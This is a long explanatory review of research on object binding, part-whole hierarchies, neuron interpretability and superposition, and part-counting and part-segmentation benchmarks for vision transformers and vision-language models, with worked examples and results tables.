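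In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) placed two dots on photographs and trained a small network to tell from a model's embeddings whether both dots were on the same object. Embeddings from MAE gave better results than those from supervised transformers, but worse results than those from DINOv2.

*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the original test's procedure and found that only 1.0% of the patch pairs came from two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. A network could therefore score well without telling individual objects apart. The paper's test used only objects of the same category and matched the distance and direction between patches. It also measured the network's own attention instead of training a probe.

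The table compares the four tests. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the percentage chance that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair.

| Test | Baseline | DINOv2 | CLIP | Supervised | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in ADE20K | 72.6 | 90.2 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 76.3 |
| Identical blobs | 50.1 | 98.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
| Two dots on photographs | 50 | 89.0 | – | 72.2 | 80.7 |
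| Objects of the same category | 50 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 64.8 | 81.2 |

The first row is for large models and the others are for smaller ones, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. In the ADE20K test, DINOv2 also processed each picture whole, while others, such as CLIP, processed it as several separate crops, which may have made it harder to link patches across crops. MAE clearly holds some information about objects. Its poor result on ADE20K shows only that this probe couldn't extract much of that information from its embeddings, not that MAE doesn't bind.

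### Binding weakens with distance

Two patches on the same object are usually close together, so a probe can achieve high accuracy without linking distant ones. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of the answer "same" changes with the distance d between two patches on one object. The results fit the curve

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c,

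where a is the size of the part that fades, λ sets how slowly it fades, and c is the floor that remains. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on photographs from COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The fading part therefore falls to 37% of its initial size at a distance of 5.5 patches and to 14% at 11. The measured probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. Since 0.44 is below one half, the probe leaned slightly towards "different" for distant patches of a single object.

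On ADE20K, accuracy for same-object pairs fell from 97.5% on the smallest objects (two to four patches) to 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more. The distance between patches seems to explain most of this drop. For pairs three to six patches apart, the probability of "same" was 0.66 or 0.67 in every size band for objects covering eight or more patches.

The decay appeared with three kinds of probe and also in CLIP. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe. Singal accepts that some decay is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features, and gives more weight to the floor.

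The floor seems to reflect an object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even when distance or size was matched. The gap was only about half as large for a simple measure of embedding similarity. The probe may therefore link two distant patches on one person partly because both show *a* person. Class information alone doesn't show which patches belong to which individual.

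Distance affects people too, but in a different way. Adeli and colleagues gave their two-dot task to 72 students, who answered correctly 90% of the time. When they answered correctly, the students were faster if both dots were on one object, but they took longer the farther apart those dots were. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects.

Recurrent models of human vision explain this slowing by having activity spread step by step between neighbouring locations, so it takes longer to reach more distant parts of the object. An ordinary vision transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take extra steps for a large object. This may be one reason distance lowers the probe's accuracy, though Singal's experiments don't identify the cause.

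DINOv3 has no recurrence, but its embeddings predicted the students' reaction times better than those of eight other models, and the predictions reproduced the effect of distance. However, Adeli and colleagues trained the predictor on human reaction times, so the result shows that the embeddings contain information about which pairs people find hard, not that the network groups patches gradually as a recurrent model does.

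### Why a same-object signal is not a hierarchy

Singal used ADE20K's part labels to compare pairs in which one patch was on a part, such as a mug's handle, and the other was on the mug itself. The probe grouped the handle with the mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug, and far more readily than it grouped patches of unrelated objects. Singal gives no figures for this comparison.

Grouping the handle with the mug is the correct answer to the question the probe was trained on. The handle lies within the mug's outline, so the training labels presumably counted the two patches as one object. The result is evidence that the network doesn't treat the handle as a separate object, but it doesn't show whether the network also represents the handle as a part of the mug.

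A same-object signal lacks the direction that a part-whole hierarchy needs. A handle is part of a mug and not the reverse, but "is on the same object as" holds both ways. The probes are symmetric by design, so they can't show which thing contains the other.

A single yes-or-no answer about whether two patches belong together also has no levels, so it can't record that they are on the same face but not the same nose. A tree with parts, faces and people needs three nested relations: same part, same face and same person. Hinton suggested using a transformer's attention heads, which normally run side by side, to represent GLOM's levels.

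Sabri and colleagues studied attention heads in ordinary vision transformers. For each patch, they calculated an "attention address", the average location from which the patch draws information. In one DINOv2 head, patches on a person's head and torso tended to share an address, while patches on another person had a different one. When they compared a pair of patches from the same person with a pair from two people, the same-person pair had closer addresses 93.5% of the time. It had more similar embeddings only 65.1% of the time. Attention addresses would therefore help to assign an eye to the right person in a picture of two people. But they don't record the division between a person's head and torso, because both share an address.

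People's responses show traces of parts even when the correct answer is "same object". Adeli and colleagues observed that participants slowed down when the dots lay on parts with different textures or were separated by a boundary within the object. A network's graded signal could contain similar traces, with higher scores for two patches on the nose than for one on the nose and one on the cheek. Scores also fall with distance, so a fair test would have to compare pairs that are equally far apart.

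### Searching for several levels in one network

Several recent methods extract parts from the embeddings of pretrained transformers. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and Paleti (2026) observe that clustering DINO's embeddings divides objects into meaningful parts, but with imprecise boundaries. In the more than 26,000 patches they examined, those straddling a boundary were harder to assign to a part. Their method, which marks boundaries using edges from the image itself, outperformed other training-free methods on four collections of images.

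The embeddings can also yield more than one level of parts and wholes. *UnSAMv2* (2025) merges neighbouring patches whose DINO embeddings are similar enough, and repeats this with several thresholds to get smaller regions nested inside objects. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) divides objects into coarse parts and each coarse part into a fixed number of sub-parts, without using part labels.

In both cases, however, the method guarantees the nesting. *Keeping Parts Honest* lets sub-parts compete only within their parent, so a sub-part can't extend outside it, and an extra training term keeps any one sub-part from covering the whole parent. These results show that the embeddings contain enough information to build a hierarchy of regions, but not that the network has built one.

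*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) instead changes the network by adding a small set of vectors, called registers, through which the patches exchange information. Different registers come to represent different parts. The method improved on earlier ones by 12 points on a measure of overlap with labelled regions. A network can therefore learn part structure without part labels when it has separate vectors to represent the parts, but this result is for a modified transformer with one set of parts.

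Modi and Rawat designed their first Asynchronous Perception Machine on the assumption that a transformer's inner layers naturally encode part-whole hierarchies. In *Modern GLOM* they write that this assumption proved wrong, but they give no measurement.

The experiment with the red cars suggests that the layers go from separating individual cars to grouping all of them, which is a hierarchy of kinds rather than parts. To look for a hierarchy of parts, researchers could train one probe for "same part" and another for "same object" on the same embeddings. They could then test whether patches classified as the same part are also classified as the same object in new images, including images of kinds of object absent from the probes' training.

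### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe learns from outlines that people drew, so it may find a human division of the scene that the network never uses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their measure of binding. They also note that what counts as an object or a feature depends on the level of description, so the person who chooses the labels partly decides what the probe can find.

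Li and colleagues looked for signs that the network uses the same-object information in two ways. They first compared the same-object scores with the attention weights in the next layer and found weak positive correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers. Then, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they altered the component of the embeddings that the probe relied on and retrained simple classifiers to segment the images. The segmentation scores below measure overlap with the labelled regions, out of 100. The last column is the network's error on its original training task.

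| Change to the component | Segmentation by class | Segmentation by object | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Shuffled among half the patches | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| Shuffled among all the patches | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

Shuffling the component among all patches reduced the score for individual objects by about a fifth and raised the training error by 9%. Giving every patch of an object the same component improved the object score by 1.9 points. The component therefore seems to matter more for separating individual objects than for recognising classes.

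The experiment lacks an important control, because shuffling any component of similar size might also do damage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established that binding causes better performance. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of how transformers represent depth, includes such a control. At layer 8, removing the direction used by a depth probe raised the error in estimated depth by 83%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

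Tartaglini and Lepori tested how the signal arises by disabling the five attention heads in the preceding layers that responded most strongly to continuous outlines. In many of the models, this lowered the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. These heads seem to help produce the same-object signal, but the experiment doesn't show what later layers do with it.

The most direct evidence that the network uses this information comes from Sabri and colleagues. They took a patch on one person and replaced the part of its query that specifies where to attend with the same part from a patch on another person. They scored the head's attention from −1 (all on the first person) to +1 (all on the second). The average score rose from −0.50 to +0.22, while random changes of the same size left it at −0.49. So this part of the query controls where the head attends. But later heads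 still attended more to the first person, so the edit didn't reassign the patch throughout the network.

A comparable experiment on parts would change which of two faces an eye is assigned to, leave the rest of the representation alone, and check whether the network's answers about the two people change to match. Assouel and colleagues did this with whole objects by swapping position signals in Qwen2-VL.

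## Do networks build their features out of parts?

Researchers can also study part-whole structure by reading a network's weights, which determine how it computes each feature from earlier ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They describe several circuits, which are sets of connected neurons or features that compute something identifiable. In the best-known one, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

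### How weights can show an arrangement

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so two neurons in neighbouring layers are often connected by a small grid of weights, such as 5 × 5. Each weight applies to one position of the earlier feature. A positive weight means the feature excites the later neuron when it appears there, and a negative weight means the feature inhibits that neuron. The car detector's grids therefore show the positions in which windows and wheels excite it.

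Here is a simplified version with invented weights and only three rows. From top to bottom, the weights are +1, 0 and −1 for windows and −1, 0 and +1 for wheels. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. The last column shows a neuron whose weights are all +1, so it ignores position.

| Picture | Output with position weights | Output without them |
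|---|---|---|
| Window above wheel | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel above window | 0 | 1 |
| Window at the top, no wheel | 0 | 0 |

Position also matters in InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Later neurons combine the two pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout instead. These circuits are evidence against the view that image classifiers detect only textures, though some connections bypass the left and right pathways.

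### How they tested their reading

Olah and colleagues made their most detailed case for a simpler feature, the curve detector. They generated images that strongly activated these neurons, looked at the photographs that activated them, and tested them on artificial curves. When they rotated a photograph, one curve detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. They also checked that the incoming weights implemented curve detection and that later neurons used the output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. They then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, concludes that any second function of these neurons would have to be rare.

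They did not report similar tests for the car detector. Their account of it depends on the weights and on whether they correctly identified the window and wheel detectors that feed it. They argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They left that test of the dog-head circuit for a later article.

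It is also unclear how common such circuits are. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other image networks, but their evidence that features recur across networks covers only simple features, and they call it anecdotal.

### Neurons with several uses

This way of reading weights works only if each neuron has an identifiable meaning. Olah and colleagues found that many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron responded to both wheels and clocks, a strong connection from it to a car detector would not prove that the network treats wheels as parts of cars. If two connected neurons had five meanings each, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relations.

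Their explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activity can be negative, have to represent three features. The network could give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a feature, it takes the scalar product of the neurons' activity with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network can identify it by ignoring negative values. If the first two are present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature's signal is half as strong as it would be alone. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

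*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. For example, a network could represent two features by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron would then respond to both features, but there would be no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

The car circuit was the main example of superposition in *Zoom In*. One layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm, since a later layer can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

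### Cammarata's reassessment

Nick Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now rejects this interpretation. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the network was not storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later use, because "nothing reads that combination". He says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

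According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, Cammarata thinks the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether dogs or cars, and pass this information to later circuits for both. He thinks they looked like dog neurons because the training photographs contain so many dogs that the images generated to activate them came out as dogs. On this account, the neurons represent something closer to a pose than to a part.

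Cammarata also reinterprets 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. According to Leiphone, it responds to a fox's pointed face, flames and a fireboat's water jets, while round things have the opposite effect. This contradicts *Zoom In*, which denied that the neuron was responding to something cats and cars have in common. The flames and water jets support the new reading, since they are neither cats nor cars, but it is harder to see how a V shape explains the response to cat legs.

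Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron's new uses branch off from its earlier ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think the neuron had two unrelated uses.

According to Leiphone, he also tested the effect of having too few neurons by reducing a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the ten should have become mixtures of unrelated features. Instead they remained interpretable but became broader, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

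Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one topic or several.

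He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is hard to test mainly because almost any two things are related in some way, so a researcher who already knows what activates a neuron can usually find a connection. A description is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do next.

### Tests and replies

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote, tested such predictions on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection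 of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most neurons had one use or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions.

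Others have questioned how much these findings help people understand a whole model. Tigges and colleagues reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token when the same rise in error was allowed. As Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person might understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together.

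*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports further criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

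Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition would cause too much interference in these neurons. She expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer's layers read from and add to, where the need for compression is much greater. If she is right, individual neurons could be readable even though the vectors passing between them mix many features.

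### Splitting features into finer ones

The usual way to deal with superposition is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activity. It learns a long list of features and tries to rebuild each activity vector x from only a few of them. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, training minimises

|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using too many features or using them too strongly. The strengths are never negative, each direction has length 1, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties.

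*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. It found additional curve detectors that filled gaps among those already known, and it separated some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. By contrast, Leiphone reports that when Cammarata used sparse autoencoders, the resulting features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. The method may therefore make some layers easier to interpret and others harder.

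A person chooses the number of features in advance, and this affects how finely the autoencoder divides things, much as the number of slots does in slot attention. An autoencoder with more features may have several where a smaller one has one, which researchers call feature splitting. In a small language model, for example, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for the letters in base64, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

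Splitting can also leave gaps in the broader features. Suppose the activity for any dog includes a vector a, and the activity for a poodle is a + p, where a and p have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder could use a dog feature for a and a separate feature for p. A poodle would activate both with strength 1, for a total of 2. But a single feature pointing along a + p can rebuild the same activity with a strength of 1.41. The penalty on total strength therefore favours using this single feature for poodles, which leaves the dog feature responding to every dog except poodles.

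Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this. Their features form nested groups, and each group learns to rebuild the activity on its own. Suppose the smallest group contains the dog feature but no poodle feature. For a poodle, the group's squared error is 1 if the dog feature responds and 2 if it doesn't. With λ = 0.1, leaving the dog feature silent would reduce the sparsity penalty by about 0.06 but increase the error by 1, so the dog feature stays active.

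### Are the levels parts or kinds?

In the dog example, the levels are kinds, not parts, since a poodle is a kind of dog. The same is true of the image networks Cammarata describes, where a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. Recursive generalization produces even looser groupings, since a steam engine is neither a kind of *Titanic* nor, in general, a part of it.

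A nested autoencoder could also learn features for parts, but the nesting alone wouldn't distinguish them from features for subtypes. Every patch on a nostril is also on a nose, just as every patch on a poodle is also on a dog. However, the "dog" and "poodle" features should both respond across a whole poodle, whereas a "nostril" feature should respond on only a small part of the nose.

Nesting is even less likely to reveal parts in language models. Text about wheels is not a special case of text about cars, so we have no particular reason to expect an autoencoder to place a wheel feature below a car feature. The language model may still represent the fact that cars have wheels, but as a relation between the two features.

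### From detecting a car to representing its parts

The car circuit is good evidence that training can produce a detector for a whole out of detectors for its parts, and that the detector can take account of their rough arrangement. But it doesn't show that the network represents those parts as belonging to one object. The simplified circuit would also output 1 for the window of a house above the wheel of a bicycle, because the neuron responds to a window above a wheel whether or not they are on the same object. The real detector has more inputs and might reject this picture, but checking for parts and their positions doesn't guarantee that it would.

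Two cars parked close together raise the same problem as two faces pressed cheek to cheek. Wholes compete for parts in a capsule network, but not in the circuit that Olah and colleagues describe, so a wheel between the cars could excite the car detector at both cars' positions. The detector outputs only the strength of its response, not which wheel contributed to it.

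## How well do vision-language models see the parts of an object?

A vision-language model answers questions, so researchers can ask it directly how many wheels a car has. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the image to count the wheels, because nearly all cars have four and a model could learn that from text alone.

### Counting parts when the number is unusual

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separates counting from recall by changing the number of parts in pictures of familiar things. The researchers used Google's image generator Nano-Banana to make a realistic picture, then to change how many of one part it showed and leave the rest of the scene alone. For example, a car gained two wheels and a gecko lost three legs. They checked every image by hand. The 554 pairs of images cover 379 subjects and 228 types of part, including parts of animals,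 buildings, flags and logos.

The main test was multiple choice. For a parrot with four legs, the question was how many legs it had, and the options were two, three, four and five. The options always included the true number and the usual one.

Fourteen of the 16 models were open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Reasoning was off by default, so the models answered without working through the problem first.

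On average, the models answered 91.6% of questions correctly for normal images and 49.5% for altered ones. People scored 98.9% on normal images and 97.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered images, at 64.6%.

The human scores are somewhat inflated. Each answer was the majority choice of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew to expect unusual numbers. Still, these two factors can hardly explain a 48-point gap.

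When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on prior knowledge over the image. But a model might also fall back on the usual number if it tried to count and got an uncertain result, so the 77% alone doesn't show that the models ignored the image.

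The difficulty of counting seems to explain some of the errors. Accuracy on altered images was 69% when there were two parts to count and 20% when there were seven or more. It also varied by subject, from 20% for bugs to 82% for buildings. An extra chimney is probably easier to see than a change in the number of a spider's legs.

An earlier test found even larger failures. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five scored 100% on ordinary images but averaged 17% on altered ones, and about 76% of their answers were the expected wrong ones. The 17% isn't directly comparable with the later test's average, because the earlier test also included chessboards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

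### Why models overlook missing parts

In CounterCount, the models gave the usual number of parts for 64 to 67% of images with parts removed, but for only 22 to 36% of images with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. A third ear on a rabbit visibly conflicts with the usual number, but a missing ear leaves only fur or background, so the model has to detect that an ear is absent.

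They did not test this explanation, and there may be another. A dog photographed from the side often has one leg hidden behind another, so a model that sees three legs and answers "four" will usually be right about the dog. Training on such photographs could teach a model to fill in missing legs, even in the CounterCount images, where every remaining part is fully visible.

Models don't always notice added parts either. When Vo and colleagues added a single leg to animals, accuracy was about 1% for birds and 2.5% for mammals. Some of the additions in CounterCount were much more obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads. Still, the difference in accuracy between missing and added parts should concern an overseer who relies on a model to notice omissions.

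### Do the models have information they don't use?

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in the questions with general words such as "animal", the results barely changed. The models evidently recognised the subject from the picture and didn't need the word "parrot" to recall that parrots have two legs.

Four other changes helped a little. The table gives the average effect on altered images in percentage points.

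| Change | Models tested | Correct answers | Answers giving the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Turn reasoning on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the parts to count | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Blurring everything except the relevant parts makes the subject harder to recognise. The resulting improvement suggests that recognising the subject is one cause of the errors, though a model can still sometimes identify the animal from a leg or feather.

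The small benefit from reasoning comes from only four models, two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Vo and colleagues ran each model once, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning tokens, then fell when they used still more. Models may reason longer about harder images, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that long reasoning causes errors.

The researchers began the attention analysis with two models, measuring how much attention each gave to the patches showing the relevant parts of an altered image as it produced its answer. Attention per patch was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. This correlation doesn't show that attention caused the correct answers, because conspicuous parts may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

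They then increased the attention directly in 14 models. If the relevant patches receive a share a of an attention head's weight, multiplying their weights by α and rescaling the total to 1 changes the share to

a′ = αa / (αa + 1 − a).

With α = 3, a share of 10% becomes 0.3 / 1.2, or 25%. The researchers applied this to 5 to 10% of the attention heads, and for some models they also blocked those heads from attending to the rest of the image.

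All 14 models improved, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The change adds nothing to the image, so the models must have had some useful information they weren't using. But the average gain of 3.3 points is small compared with the 42-point drop between normal and altered images. It may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best for each model. Someone using the method on a new picture would also need to know where the relevant parts were.

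### Does the arrangement of parts matter to a model?

A model can count the legs in a picture without detecting how they fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests sensitivity to arrangement using pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

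They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small corrections. At each step, the model predicted one correction that would make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another that would make the second look more like an elephant. Combining the two corrections produced pieces that could form either picture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 vision models, which classify images but don't hold conversations, on 72 pairs of animals drawn from nine types. A model scored a point only if it recognised both animals in a pair, so random guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9).

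| Model | Training or design | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | sees only small regions | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional network trained on labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer trained to match images to captions | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% with label training and 75.0% for SigLIP), so an ordinary recognition test would miss the large difference in their sensitivity to arrangement. The best models came close to human performance.

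BagNet's low score is evidence that the joins between pieces don't reveal the answer. Training methods that make networks rely less on texture raised scores on tests that set an object's shape against its texture, but barely improved recognition of the anagrams. So a network can rely less on texture without getting better at combining distant parts of a shape.

In DINOv2, that combination seems to happen mainly in the middle layers. Restricting patches in those layers to information from neighbours at most two patches away sharply reduced the score, while blocking those neighbours and leaving only more distant patches made almost no difference. Distant patches can evidently affect how a network of this family recognises the whole, even though Singal found that DINOv3's same-object signal weakens with distance.

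These results are about arrangement in general, not anatomical parts. The pieces are squares, and the same square might show part of a wolf's ear in one picture and part of an elephant's leg in the other. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how models compose objects from parts.

Sensitivity to arrangement also does not guarantee that a vision-language model will describe an object correctly. Gemma 3 processes images with a version of SigLIP, yet all three Gemma 3 models in CounterCount did worse on altered images.

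### Can models point to the parts they name?

Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PARTONOMY*, asked models to select the correct list of an object's visible parts and then outline each part. Their main test set has 1,068 images of 534 types of object, with 862 types of part. It includes specialised objects, such as an agricultural aeroplane with a spraying rig. The questions cover three tasks:

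- Identification: choose and outline the visible parts of an object.
- Comparison: choose and outline the parts that it shares with another type of object, or those that the other type lacks.
- Part-whole reasoning: identify the parts and then the object, or the object and then the parts.

Each question offers five lists of parts to choose from. The wrong lists are close to the right one but add, remove or replace a plausible part, such as one found on other aeroplanes.

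The researchers score an outline by the ratio that mean best overlap also uses, the shared area of the predicted region P and the labelled region L divided by their total area:

overlap = |P ∩ L| / |P ∪ L|.

Suppose the two regions each contain 100 pixels and share 50. Together they cover 150 pixels, so the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. The benchmark's gIoU score is the average of this ratio over all the labelled parts.

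LISA-13B, a model that produces both text and outlines, scored 5.9% on identification before fine-tuning on labelled parts from three other collections and 33.6% after. The table compares this improvement with the results of three similar models, including PLUM, which Blume and colleagues designed.

| Model | Overlap before fine-tuning | Overlap after | Correct lists before | Correct lists after |
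|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 5.9% | 33.6% | 21.9% | 30.7% |
| PixelLM-13B | 6.8% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 16.5% |
| GLaMM | 5.3% | 36.6% | 48.6% | 30.1% |
| PLUM | 14.5% | 36.2% | 60.2% | 42.1% |

The original scores understated what the models could learn to do. One reason is that LISA and similar models draw an outline only after producing a special marker, which they often failed to produce. A model could therefore score low even if it could see the part.

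The older models had already trained on labelled parts, so a lack of such data doesn't fully explain the low scores. The fine-tuning examples came partly from the same collections, but Blume and colleagues had turned them into questions and answers like those in the test. Practice with this format may account for much of the improvement.

Fine-tuning improved the models' outlines but not their ability to identify which parts were visible. Three of the four models chose fewer correct lists afterwards. LISA chose more, and its lists included 98.0% of the visible parts, up from 67.3%, but the share of listed parts that were correct fell from 88.4% to 75.5%. Choosing lists at random gives about 76% on both measures. LISA had learned to choose more complete lists, even if they included parts that weren't there.

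Every model was 7 to 19 percentage points better at naming the object when it chose the parts first. The reverse effect was weaker. Naming the object first improved the outlines of all four original models, but after fine-tuning it improved only LISA's overlap score.

*InstructPart* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the part needed for a household task. Given an instruction such as "Turn on the faucet", a model has to outline the handle. Across ten models, the overlap with the correct region averaged 22.6% when the question named the part and 17.5% when it gave only the task. Fine-tuning a model on images from the paper's dataset roughly doubled its performance.

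Both benchmarks tested models that are now old. PLUM, for example, builds on LLaVA, a vision-language model from 2023. The results are good evidence that training for a specific task matters, but a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 could outline parts.

### Outlining a whole, a part and a smaller part

Models like PLUM need to connect a name to a region. Segment Anything starts from a click instead of a name, and it returns three masks because a click could be meant to select a whole object, a part or a smaller part. If it returned only one mask, training on all three answers would push it towards an average of the three that matched none of them.

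During training, the model compares each of its three masks with the labelled region and learns only from the one with the smallest error. Suppose the click is on a shirt button, the labelled region is the whole shirt, and the three masks overlap with it by 85%, 30% and 1%. Training improves only the first mask, so the other two can come to represent something else. When the labelled region for a similar click is the button, a different mask is likely to fit best. Over many examples, the three outputs tend to specialise in wholes, parts and smaller parts.

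The model also estimates how well each mask fits, so a program can rank the masks without a person. But this training doesn't require the smaller masks to lie inside the larger ones. Three masks also can't cover every hierarchy. For example, a click on a nostril could refer to any of four levels: the nostril, the nose, the face or the person.

### Where the strongest models stand

CounterCount did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so its average of 49.5% may understate what the strongest models can now do. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The test includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly.

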